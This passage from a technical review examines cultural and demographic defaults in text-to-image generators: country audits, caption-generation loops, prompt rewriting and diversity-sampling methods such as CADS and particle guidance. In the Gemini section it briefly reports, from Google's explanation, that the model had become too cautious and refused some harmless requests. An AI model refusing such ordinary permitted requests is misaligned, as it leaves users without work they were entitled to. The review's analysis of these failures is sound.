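When the prompt named no country, only the United States and India scored above 3. Americans and Canadians rated DALL-E 2's houses 3.95 on average, compared with 2.09 among everyone else. Naming the country raised the rating in all 27 countries, with the smallest gain in the United States. Ratings rose by 1.44 points for DALL-E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion.

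Some of the gain may come from the word "typical", which appeared only in the prompts that named a country. The ratings also don't measure variety, because a generator could get a 5 for every picture by drawing the same convincing Japanese house each time. The study probably missed the people the pictures served worst. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tried to recruit in 88 countries, but got too few answers from Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia, and none from Egypt. South Africa was the only African country with enough participants.

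Newer open models have a similar default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five of them, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on 36 subjects, such as a chef, a house and a dessert. The prompts named China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria, the United States or no country. The researchers clustered the pictures by their CLIP features and measured how similarly two countries' pictures were spread over the clusters, with 1 meaning identically. Pictures for the United States and for no country matched most closely (0.892), followed by those for China and Korea (0.888) and for Kenya and Nigeria (0.864). In all five models, the pictures for the United States and for no country also looked more modern than traditional.

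Those figures depend on what CLIP can detect, and it is doubtful that CLIP can reliably measure how well an image represents a place. When Basu, Babu and Pruthi used its text–image score to pick the more representative of two pictures, the choice matched that of residents 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Training captions are a likely reason for the default. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the country from English captions of 20 common things in three large collections of web images. Of the captions that mentioned a place, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones.

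More than half of the captions mentioned no place. In the LAION collection, the share of captions without a place was 17% for hotels and 83% for kitchens. These captions matter most for the prompt "a kitchen", but the method can only locate a picture if its caption gives a clue, so nobody knows where their pictures come from. Because of reporting bias, these pictures could be even more American than those the method can locate.

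### When the prompt names a country

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measured how much variety remains when the prompt names the country. Four open models each generated 250 pictures for every combination of 16 countries and ten everyday things, such as a car, a house and a cooking pot, for a total of 160,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered questions about each picture, such as what the walls were made of, and its answers matched those of human annotators 86% of the time.

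Some of the defaults were extreme. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed 99% of Egyptian houses as stone and 88% of British houses as brick. Across all four models, 77% of cars in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road behind them, while 85% of cars in the United States had a paved one. Most British houses are brick, so a high percentage alone doesn't prove that a model is exaggerating.

Comparing the generated pictures with photographs is more informative. Basu, Singh and colleagues scored variety as (e^H − 1)/(n − 1), where H is the entropy of the answers, using natural logarithms, and n is the number of possible answers. Like normalised entropy, this score runs from 0 to 1, but it is lower for uneven shares, so the 70%, 20% and 10% cookies would score 0.61 instead of 0.73. GeoDE, a collection of photographs taken for researchers by people around the world, scored 0.60 for the objects and 0.42 for the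 backgrounds. The generated pictures scored lower, at 0.44 and 0.31.

Gemini also rated how wealthy each scene looked, from 1 to 5. Scenes for India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. FLUX.1-dev had a much smaller gap because it made almost everything look polished. Residents' ratings correlated well with Gemini's (0.76), but the researchers could not recruit any Nigerians for this check.

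When all the measures were combined, Egypt had the most varied pictures despite its stone houses, while India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the least varied. Poorer countries therefore did not get less variety overall. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found a similar narrowing within the United States. Open models could draw many American places distinctively when the prompt named them, but a prompt that named only the country produced a narrow stereotype.

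Basu, Bahl and colleagues compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.3 with pictures from LAION, its training data. They used prompts such as "photo of a car in India". The generated pictures were moderately realistic but covered almost none of the range of the training pictures, which were 2.7 times as varied on average. Generated Indian cars looked old and dilapidated, while the training pictures showed many kinds of car. Some of the difference arises because web photographs show things in more settings than such a short prompt asks for.

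### Why a recognisable country can be a narrow one

What makes a country recognisable may be uncommon even there, as red hair is among the Irish. In a hypothetical country, 60% of houses are apartment blocks, 30% are plain detached houses and 10% are domed stone houses. In the rest of the world the shares are 50%, 49% and 1%. The fourth column below gives the chance that a house is in this country if half of the houses a viewer might see are there and half are elsewhere:

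| House | Share in the country | Share elsewhere | Chance that it is in the country | Share under guidance, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 60% | 50% | 55% | 8% |
| Plain detached house | 30% | 49% | 38% | 1% |
| Domed stone house | 10% | 1% | 91% | 91% |

If a generator drew houses at the country's real rates, the average chance in the fourth column would be 53%. Drawing only domed houses would raise that average to 91% but leave out nine-tenths of the country's houses.

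The last column uses the density tilted by guidance, p(x|t)³ / p(x)², and assumes that the country supplies very few of the training pictures. The mix of house types across all the training pictures is then nearly the same as the mix elsewhere, and the domed house rises from 10% to 91%. If the country supplied half of all the house pictures, the domed house would rise to only 27%, because it would be less unusual in the training data. Guidance should therefore caricature countries that are rare in the training data more than common ones. Real samplers only approximate the tilted density, and none of these audits tested this prediction.

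Reporting bias could add to the effect, since a tourist at a monument is more likely to write "Egypt" in a caption than someone photographing an ordinary apartment block in Cairo. More pictures from a country don't necessarily mean more variety. Basu, Bahl and colleagues found that Norway appeared more often than Mexico in LAION, but its pictures were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

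*Exposing Blindspots* found similar shortcuts when models edited existing pictures. When asked to change a scene into another country's style, they often added a flag or changed the colours but left the clothes and buildings much as they were. Scenes for countries other than the United States tended to turn into drawings or paintings. The researchers judged this by eye from the outputs of two models, and the word "style" in the instruction may have led the models to produce paintings.

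### The language of the prompt

A prompt's language can also suggest a country. In LAION's Spanish captions, South America accounts for 26.4% of the places mentioned, compared with 1.8% in the English ones. A model trained on both might therefore draw a different default house for "una casa" than for "a house".

*Where Culture Fades* (2025) found that prompts in languages other than English often produced pictures that were culturally neutral or leaned toward English-speaking countries. In the two models studied closely, the cultural knowledge was present but only weakly active. Strengthening a small set of neurons brought more of that knowledge into the pictures without retraining the model.

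In other cases the prompt's language has too much influence and can override the culture that the prompt names, according to research summarised in *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026). *SoS* (2026) tested this conflict on a large scale. Native speakers translated prompts about 171 cultures from English into 13 other languages, and seven models drew a picture for each from the same seed. Whether the language has too much or too little influence probably depends on how well a model handles it. Midjourney's failure to draw a horse for the Finnish word "hevonen" is an extreme case of a language having no useful effect.

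The language of a prompt may also affect variety. Researchers at Universidad Europea in Spain generated 359 portraits of women with Copilot, Leonardo, Firefly and Midjourney, using 36 prompts in English and Spanish. The prompts covered three ages and included neutral descriptions and advertising phrases such as "supermodel". Infobae reported that the portraits mostly showed young, thin, white women, and that the Spanish prompts gave less variety than the English ones. Firefly produced some Black and Latina women for English prompts, but only a single type of woman for Spanish ones.

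This is weak evidence about language. If the 359 portraits were spread evenly, each combination of tool and language would have about 45, covering several ages and descriptions. But Infobae also says that each tool made 15 to 17 portraits per prompt, which would add up to more than 2,000, so the size of each comparison is unclear. Commercial tools may also translate prompts first. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that DALL-E 3 and Imagen turned every prompt into English, whatever its original language. In such a system, a difference between the portraits from Spanish and English prompts could come from the translation.

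### A loop of pictures and captions

All of these experiments used a prompt once. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) instead ran an image generator and a captioning model in a loop without human input. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times.

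Hintze and colleagues wanted the starting prompts to be as different as possible. A language model wrote scenes of up to 30 words, and a search program replaced the least unusual ones over 2,000 rounds until it had 100 prompts. One described a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell the public on a fragile peace deal. The researchers ran every prompt at seven temperatures for the captioning model, from 0.1 to 1.3 (the most random), for 700 runs in total. The image generator kept its standard guidance strength of 7.5.

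The prime minister's run began with a man who looked like a politician in front of a newspaper, moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs also lost their subjects. The final captions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting prompts in cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), nearly as far as different starting prompts were from each other on average (0.90). Higher temperatures made each caption differ more from the one before (a typical distance of 0.22 instead of 0.13) but hardly changed where the runs ended.

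Hintze and colleagues sorted the final captions into 12 groups:

- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- Gothic cathedral interiors
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- domestic scenes and food
- palatial interiors
- villages and pastoral scenes
- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

The researchers call these pictures "visual elevator music". The number 12 is only a rough summary. The sorting method, k-means, divides texts into as many groups as the user requests, and the researchers chose 12 because adding more groups beyond that didn't help much. When they sorted the 100 runs at each temperature separately, they got about 15 to 20 groups. If the groups were distinct endpoints, all 700 runs together would have at least as many as any 100 of them. Some groups are also broad. For example, "sports and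 action" could cover very different pictures.

Hintze and colleagues also tested other models, combining four image generators with four captioning models and running each combination 40 times. The pictures again ended in clusters of similar scenes. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from one pass to the next, while the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. But three of the four captioning models were variants of LLaVA, and all eight models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

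### What each caption discards

The prime minister's first picture can show a worried man with papers, but not that the peace deal is fragile. LLaVA then describes only what is visible in the picture, and can't fit all of it into 50 words. The generator fills in whatever the caption omits with a default, and the next caption may describe that default as though someone had asked for it.

Each caption depends only on the picture before it, and each picture only on the caption before it and on random noise. Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain. It follows that the mutual information between the starting prompt and the current caption can never increase:

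I(start; caption k + 1) ≤ I(start; caption k)

A detail lost during repeated captioning can reappear only by chance. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each pass, it has a 12% chance of surviving 20 passes and a 0.003% chance of surviving 100. A higher temperature adds variation but can't recover a specific lost detail, such as the prime minister.

This explains why the starting picture stops affecting the loop's output, but not why lighthouses are a common result. Hintze and colleagues suggest that the motifs reflect common subjects in the training data, such as stock photography and tourist pictures. They did not vary the training data, and a motif could also become common because the models reproduce it reliably. Suppose a loop has only two motifs, and each pass has a 20% chance of turning a politician into a lighthouse and a 1% chance of the reverse. In the long run, lighthouses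 will make up 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the pictures, even if the training data contains far more politicians.

Longer runs fit the idea that these motifs are hard to leave. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a press release about the study, reports that runs of up to 1,000 passes settled after about 100 and sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred passes later. Some subjects also last longer than others. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier study of such loops, toilets and fire hydrants appeared in fewer than 40% of the pictures from the tenth pass on, while people, elephants, trains and apples lasted better.

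The instructions may have shaped the motifs too. Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could encourage stormy seas and dramatic light. A plainer instruction might lead to less dramatic endpoints. Longer captions would discard less detail, but the researchers could not measure how much this helped because their distance measure's results for short and long texts can't be compared.

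### Is culture already stagnating?

A computer scientist who studies creativity draws a much larger conclusion from the loop in an essay published by Fortune as *Visual elevator music* (2026) and by The News Minute as *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation*. The essay argues that culture increasingly passes through systems that summarise, caption and regenerate it, and that stagnation is "already happening". It concedes that few people run such loops, that human captions also lose detail, and that the experiment involved no retraining on generated pictures. It treats the loop as a diagnostic tool for seeing what these systems preserve when nobody intervenes.

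That is a reasonable use of the experiment, but people usually do intervene. Someone who wants a picture of a prime minister will notice an empty red room and ask again, which restores the lost information. In the earlier example, a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each pass. If a user notices and restores it half of the times it is missing, it will be present about 91% of the time, however long the loop runs. Users can also reduce variety if they keep choosing familiar pictures, and the experiment tested neither effect.

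Convergence also occurs among people. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments in which people passed stories or drawings along a chain from memory, and the content drifted toward what they already expected. In drawing experiments where people could respond to one another, the drawings stayed more varied.

Repeated editing is closer to what users do. In *Exposing Blindspots*, five models edited pictures for five rounds, each time with the same instruction to make the picture represent a given subject in a given country. Seventeen people with close knowledge of the six countries then rated the pictures for quality and cultural accuracy. For four of the models, the average of the two ratings fell in every country, by 6% to 70%, while CLIPScore changed by about 5% at most. The average rating changed much less for the fifth model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by between −10% and +2%.

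With those four models, ratings for American pictures fell by 62% to 69%, about as much as ratings for Nigerian pictures. The decline therefore looks more like general damage from repeated editing than a drift toward American culture. Showing cultural stagnation would require measuring the pictures people publish over several years, which neither the loop nor the editing experiment did.

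## Rewriting the prompt before generation

The captions in Hintze and colleagues' loop discarded detail at every pass. A language model can instead add detail to a short prompt before the image generator receives it. For example, if a user types "a cookie", the generator might receive "a star-shaped gingerbread cookie on a blue plate in morning light". This is called prompt rewriting, or prompt expansion when the new text is longer.

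Siddhartha Datta and his colleagues at Google made an early case for rewriting prompts before generation in *Prompt Expansion for Adaptive Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They pointed out that users have to write specific prompts to get good pictures, and that even those pictures can be repetitive. Their language model turned one query into a set of longer prompts, and people judged the resulting pictures more attractive and more varied than those from other methods.

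### A mixture of detailed prompts

With a rewriter in place, the distribution of pictures for a short prompt becomes a mixture:

p(x | short) = Σ p(x | detailed) × p(detailed | short)

The sum runs over every detailed prompt the rewriter might write. The first factor comes from the image generator and the second from the rewriter. The rewriter can therefore add variety, but it can also introduce a new default.

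Suppose a generator draws only round cookies for the prompt "a cookie". When a prompt names another shape, it draws that shape 90% of the time and a round cookie otherwise. If a rewriter adds "round" to 60% of prompts, "star-shaped" to 25% and "square" to 15%, the pictures will be 64% round, 22.5% stars and 13.5% squares. The normalised entropy of the shapes rises from 0 to 0.81. If the rewriter added "round" 98% of the time, almost all the cookies would still be round.

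It matters whether the program writes a new prompt for each picture or reuses one rewrite for the whole batch. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, split the entropy of the pictures into two parts:

H(pictures) = average H(pictures | one detailed prompt) + I(pictures; detailed prompts)

The second part, the mutual information, here measures how much the pictures differ because their prompts differ. In the cookie example, the total is 1.29 bits, with 1.10 from the rewriter and 0.19 from the generator's occasional failure to follow the rewritten prompt. With a single fixed rewrite, the second part is zero. If that rewrite said "star-shaped", 90% of the batch would be stars, a new default nearly as strong as the old one.

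Each extra rewrite adds less than the one before. If n prompts are equally likely and their pictures never overlap, the second part equals log₂ n. Going from one prompt to two adds one bit, but going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.07 bits.

### Why a generator needs the help

A generator that had learned its training data perfectly would already respond to "a cookie" with round, star-shaped and square cookies in the same proportions as the data. Rewriting the prompt to specify a shape, with shapes chosen in those proportions, would then change nothing. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, explain why a diffusion model can fall short of this. To combine its predictions for "white cat" and "black cat" into one for "cat", the model would have to weight each by how probable the unfinished picture is under that prompt,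 but it learns only the gradients of these probabilities.

They illustrated this with four clusters of points, labelled as white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats. They trained a small model on the four two-word prompts, then prompted it with "cat". With a guidance strength of 3, nearly all the samples landed between the two cat clusters, where there was hardly any training data. The samples' Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, was 1.03, compared with 1.82 for the real cats. In the opposite test, a model trained only on "dog", "cat", "black" and "white" handled "black dog" much better.

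Real generators are trained partly on short captions, so the prompt "cat" is closer to their training data than to this toy model's. However, developers now also train on many long captions written by other models, which may make short prompts less typical of the training data. That would fit Adamkiewicz and colleagues' finding that newer generators need very detailed prompts to produce pictures useful for training classifiers.

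### What expansion gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues then tested real generators on prompts of four lengths, with 5,000 prompts of each length and 20 pictures per prompt. For the expanded version, the language model Gemma 3 wrote 20 sentences of about 30 words from each prompt, one for each picture. Consistency is the score from a model that answers yes-or-no questions about whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large:

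| Median words in prompt | Vendi score, original | Vendi score, expanded | Consistency, original | Consistency, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 14.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 5.49 | 12.11 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 9.14 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 3.97 | 7.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

For one-word prompts, expansion made the pictures 2.6 times as varied and slightly raised an automatic attractiveness score (from 5.01 to 5.24). It also almost removed the gap between this model and the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose score rose from 9.23 to 15.07. But expansion made the pictures match the prompt less closely at every prompt length.

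The second column shows that, without fresh rewrites, longer prompts produce less varied pictures. When nine annotators compared sets of 16 pictures, they judged the set from a one-word prompt more diverse than the set from an eight-word prompt 79% of the time.

Gemma wrote its 20 sentences in one reply and was instructed to make them different, so the procedure is closer to covering the options than to sampling them. A system that sends a separate request for each picture might repeatedly get the language model's most likely cookie, and so gain less than the table shows.

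In comparisons with real photographs, expansion usually helped the generated pictures cover more of the photographs' range, but a larger share of them fell outside it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which tends to add different details from those photographers record. This mismatch hardly matters to a baker looking for ideas, but a researcher who wants a realistic sample would do better with captions of real photographs, because then the weights p(detailed | short) come from the photographs.

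### When the prompt is already long

Ruan and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words. For each prompt, they generated six images from the first sentence, six from the first three sentences and six from the whole text. In every generator they tested, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell as the text got longer. Even details the full text didn't specify, such as a person's hairstyle or the background layout, became more alike.

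Longer prompts have a strong tendency to produce less varied outputs, but this isn't a mathematical necessity. Some researchers argue that it is, because additional information can never increase entropy. That is true only on average over all the details a writer might add. A particular detail can increase entropy. For example, "a cookie in an unusual shape" should produce more shapes than "a cookie". A prompt rewriter could in principle look for such details.

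Expanding these long prompts worked badly. With Qwen-Image, it raised one version of the Vendi score from 1.32 to 4.09, but fidelity to the prompt fell from 86.6 to 42.4 out of 100. Ruan and colleagues suggest that prompts this long would need a specially tuned rewriter. Their own method, PromptMoG, doesn't change the words. It shifts the prompt's numerical representation a fixed distance in one of about 50 directions and adds a little noise. This kept fidelity at 84.8 but raised the Vendi score only to 1.49. Someone who has written 300 words has probably settled most of what they care about, and would presumably prefer this smaller gain to a large loss of fidelity.

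### Rewriters trained on a reward

Developers can also train a model specifically to rewrite prompts. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) built one called Promptist. They fine-tuned a language model on prompts that people had engineered by hand, then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites whose pictures were attractive and still matched the original request. People preferred the resulting pictures to those from manually engineered prompts.

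The training has the same weakness as rewards for image generators. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Promptist tends to attach similar phrases to the end of every prompt. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between 16 rewrites of the same prompt, here with ImageReward as the reward:

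| Rewriter | Reward | Diversity of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Promptist | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Promptist's most frequent phrases, added by a rule | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PAG, Yun and colleagues' method | 0.83 | 0.29 |

On very short prompts, the simple rule even got higher rewards than Promptist with each of four generators that neither had used in training, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. Promptist, a trained language model, was in effect adding stock phrases, and it used more computation than the rule to do so.

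A GFlowNet is a model that learns to produce outputs with probability proportional to their reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest reward. The two are closer in prompt rewriting, because the objective that Yun and colleagues give includes a KL penalty, and PAG aims at exactly the distribution that is optimal under that objective. If the penalty strength is the same, Promptist's collapse must come from how its training approaches that target.

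With plain GFlowNet training, the rewrites also became less varied over time. Yun and colleagues observed that a growing share of the network's units became inactive, so PAG periodically resets part of the network. It also replays earlier rewrites with high rewards and gives feedback on unfinished ones. Removing that feedback lowered diversity from 0.32 to 0.16 in one test.

These figures measure how much the texts vary, but two differently worded prompts can still produce the same picture. Yun and colleagues also generated the 16 rewrites with beam search, which looks for the most probable texts, so sampling randomly from the same rewriters might produce more variety.

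### From DALL-E 2 to Gemini

OpenAI introduced a correction for pictures of people in its generator DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022, according to a tweet reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*. It applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI wrote in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In an internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

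The announcement did not explain the technique. Users soon investigated it by asking for a person holding a sign, without specifying the sign's text. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", which suggested that the system was adding such words to the prompt. In terms of the mixture formula, adding these words amounts to a fresh draw for each picture, but only for one or two attributes.

With DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI had a language model write the whole description. A ChatGPT user makes a request in ordinary words, and the language model turns it into a detailed prompt for the image generator. This step can also enforce rules. In tests described in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the system could refuse a request for a public figure or modify it so that the picture no longer showed that person. A user who sees only the picture cannot tell whether an unexpected detail came from a safety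 rule, an attempt at variety or the language model's tendencies.

The best-known failure involved Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users posted pictures it had generated of German Second World War soldiers as Black and Asian people, along with pictures that made similar errors about other historical figures. Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

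Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the error in a company blog post the next day. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range. But the tuning failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not produce one. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say how much of the "tuning" took place in the prompt and how much in training.

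The first fault amounts to using the wrong weights in the mixture. For "a soldier", the rewriter can reasonably spread the weights across different ethnicities. For "a German soldier in 1943", the date and the army largely determine ethnicity, although the prompt doesn't name a race. A rule that checks only whether the user has named a race or gender will treat both prompts as leaving ethnicity open. To avoid this error, the rewriter has to estimate what the whole prompt implies, which requires historical knowledge as well as a list of words.

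Overcorrection can also be harder to notice. Balestri suspected it in the later Gemini model that drew mostly women. Any single picture of a woman fits the prompt "a person", so people would notice the skew only by counting.

### Instructions the user never sees

In some recent generators, a language model processes the prompt without producing new text. Qwen-Image, for example, passes the language model's internal representation of the prompt directly to the part that generates the image. The language model also receives a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developers, typically to describe colours, quantities and positions in detail.

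Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, tested whether this arrangement affects how people look in the pictures. They compared four generators that use a language model this way with four that don't, on 1,024 prompts built from 256 occupations, with ten pictures per prompt. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far the pictures are from equal shares of every gender, age group, ethnicity and type of appearance.

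The four generators with language models had higher scores on average. This is weak evidence against language models, since the generators also differ in training data and design. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.886 without a language model, while SANA1.5 scored 0.859 with one. The scores are high partly because equal shares are a strange standard for some attributes. For example, the original age groups included babies and children, who seldom work as accountants. Park and colleagues found similar overall trends when they used only adult age groups, and they acknowledge that the right reference depends on the context.

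Changing the instructions in the same generator is a cleaner test. For prompts that named only an occupation, the bias scores were:

| Instructions | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewritten user prompt, default system prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

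Removing the default system prompt made little difference, so it cannot be the main source of the skew. A general instruction to be fair made the scores slightly worse. FairPro, Park and colleagues' method, did best. It has the generator's language model identify which stereotypes a particular prompt might trigger, then write a new system prompt that varies only what the user left open. For SANA1.5, FairPro also slightly lowered the text–image score, from 0.275 to 0.262.

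The poor result for rewriting the user's prompt may be due more to those particular rewrites than to rewriting in general. In the one example that Park and colleagues give, "A doctor" became "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the settings but leaves the doctor's appearance to the generator's defaults. If all ten pictures shared one rewrite, as the description of the method suggests, the rewriter also could not add variety between pictures.

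Park and colleagues also show that a fixed rewrite can increase bias. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B expand each of the 256 occupations into a single long description. Some of the descriptions contained words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s", though the original prompts mentioned neither gender nor age. They break down the results from a second automatic judge for six generators, and bias scores rose in all six. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the score rose from 0.756 to 0.841. A rewriter that writes "his" for one occupation and "her" for another can look balanced overall, even though every batch of ten images shows only one gender.

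FairPro treats each prompt separately, which could help with the error Gemini made because the language model works from the whole request. But the benchmark covers modern occupations, not historical scenes, so it doesn't test this.

### Hidden edits and the alternatives

The simplest objection to rewriting is that it changes what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "a simple icon of a bird". The user wants the generic bird that the generator would have drawn without rewriting, not a kingfisher over a misty river. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the language model can add a stereotype to the prompt before the image generator starts, as happened in Park and colleagues' expansions.

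Leaving the prompt alone also has drawbacks for people who want something other than the default. If 98% of cookies come out round, a user who keeps trying the same prompt will need 50 pictures on average to get another shape, and a batch of four will contain one only 8% of the time. Adding a word is quicker, but the user first has to notice which details the generator filled in. The new word can also introduce other defaults. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, so a user who has corrected the gender may then have to correct the ethnicity and the hair.

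A developer can reduce both problems by showing the rewritten prompt and letting the user edit it. OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3 returned the revised prompt along with the picture. Users could then notice an added "his", but only if they read the text, and a long paragraph under every picture is easy to skip. Generators like Qwen-Image have no rewritten text to show. Park and colleagues had the language model turn its internal representations back into words to see what it might have assumed, and the demographic details in those words agreed with the pictures only 64% of the time.

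Asking the user first respects their intent most but is the slowest approach. *Promptify* (2023) describes a compromise in which a language model suggests subjects and styles, and the user picks from them, steers further suggestions and compares the resulting pictures in groups. In a study with 14 people, users found it more useful than a common prompting tool and reported less mental effort. That sample is too small to show how it would suit the general public, and the study did not measure whether the suggestions were themselves stereotyped. A list that suggested only round cookies would not help the user consider other shapes. Richter and Papadakis's programming tool had the same limitation, since it asked the user nothing when all of its programs followed the same reading.

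Many image tools already return several pictures at once, so they can offer several readings of a prompt without asking the user a question. The program would write a different expansion for each picture and print the distinguishing words underneath, such as "star-shaped" or "with a bite taken out". This adds labels to the approach Hutchinson and colleagues call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". One of four pictures could be the plain version, for users who want it. But ten open details with three options each allow 59,049 combinations, far more than four pictures can cover, so the program still has to choose which details to vary. If a developer has it vary the plate and the lighting, every cookie may still be round.

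## Methods that make a batch of outputs differ

Developers can also get more variety by changing how the program samples a batch of pictures, without rewording the prompt or retraining the model. Some of these methods use a diversity objective, a term that rewards differences between outputs. Researchers often measure the resulting variety with the Vendi score.

### The Vendi score

To calculate the score for a batch of n pictures, a neural network turns each picture into a vector. The program puts the similarities between all the vectors in a table S, in which each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself, and divides the table by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result add up to 1, and the score is:

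Vendi score = exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ)

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as the effective number of distinct images. If all n images are identical, every entry in S is 1. One eigenvalue of S/n is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is exp(0) = 1. If the images have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n, the sum is ln n, and the score is n. Two images with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and score 1.38.

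If only shape counts, and different shapes have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are the shares of each shape. A batch of seven round cookies and one star then scores 1.46, and a batch with four of each scores 2. Like normalised entropy, the Vendi score is highest when the shares are equal, so raising it favours covering the options equally over sampling them at the learned rates. A badly distorted picture also counts as different, so quality has to be checked separately.

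### Adding noise to the prompt

Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, garble the prompt at the start of sampling and gradually restore it. At each step, CADS replaces the prompt's numerical representation with:

noisy prompt = √a × prompt + s √(1 − a) × noise

Here s sets the amount of noise, and a rises from 0 to 1. In the standard settings for text prompts, the generator gets pure noise instead of the prompt for the first 10% of the sampling schedule. The prompt fades in over the next 30% and is intact for the rest, so the pictures can start to diverge before it takes effect.

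With Stable Diffusion at a guidance strength of 9, CADS raised the Vendi score from 4.80 to 6.41 and left the CLIP-based score for prompt fit unchanged at 0.31. On ImageNet, weakening guidance at the start without CADS raised recall, the share of the real photographs' range that the generated pictures cover, from 0.32 to 0.39, while CADS reached 0.62. Sadat and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra randomness in CADS.

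Later tests found a larger loss of quality. When Khanuja and colleagues applied CADS to four newer generators, the preference score HPSv3 fell by 14% to 24%. DRIFT's developers had seen no noticeable gain from adding noise to the prompt only during generation, perhaps because their reward-trained models had little variety left for the noise to bring out.

### Pushing the pictures apart

CADS treats each picture separately, so two of them can still come out alike by chance. Particle guidance, which Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, introduced, generates the whole batch together. At every step, it gives each unfinished picture xᵢ an extra push:

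push = −α × gradient of Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function k is close to 1 for two nearly identical pictures and falls toward 0 as they differ more, and α sets the strength of the push. Each picture therefore moves away from those it most resembles, while the ordinary denoising step still moves it toward a plausible picture for the prompt.

Corso and colleagues generated batches of four images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance strengths from 6 to 10. At the same CLIP or attractiveness score, the batches were usually more varied than independent samples. Comparing images by a neural network's features worked better than comparing their compressed pixels, probably because a small shift in position changes many pixels but little of what the picture shows.

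The push can also move a picture away from anything the model would normally draw. Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya (2026) report in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* that this produces visible artefacts. Their method, EDDY, uses interactions between pictures that leave each picture's distribution unchanged as long as the pictures are independent. These interactions can't create variety by themselves, so EDDY also starts the batch from negatively correlated noise, where one picture's noise tends to be low where another's is high, though each is ordinary noise on its own. With FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein and SDXL, EDDY gave better quality and prompt fit than earlier forms of particle guidance at the same level of diversity.

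### Choosing the starting noise

Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, change only each picture's starting noise. Their method, DivIn, has the model predict the finished picture from that noise twice, once with the prompt and once without. The distance between the two predictions, U, measures how much the prompt changes the prediction. Across 1,000 prompts, those with a higher average U tended to produce less varied pictures (correlation −0.4).

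DivIn then adjusts the noise x:

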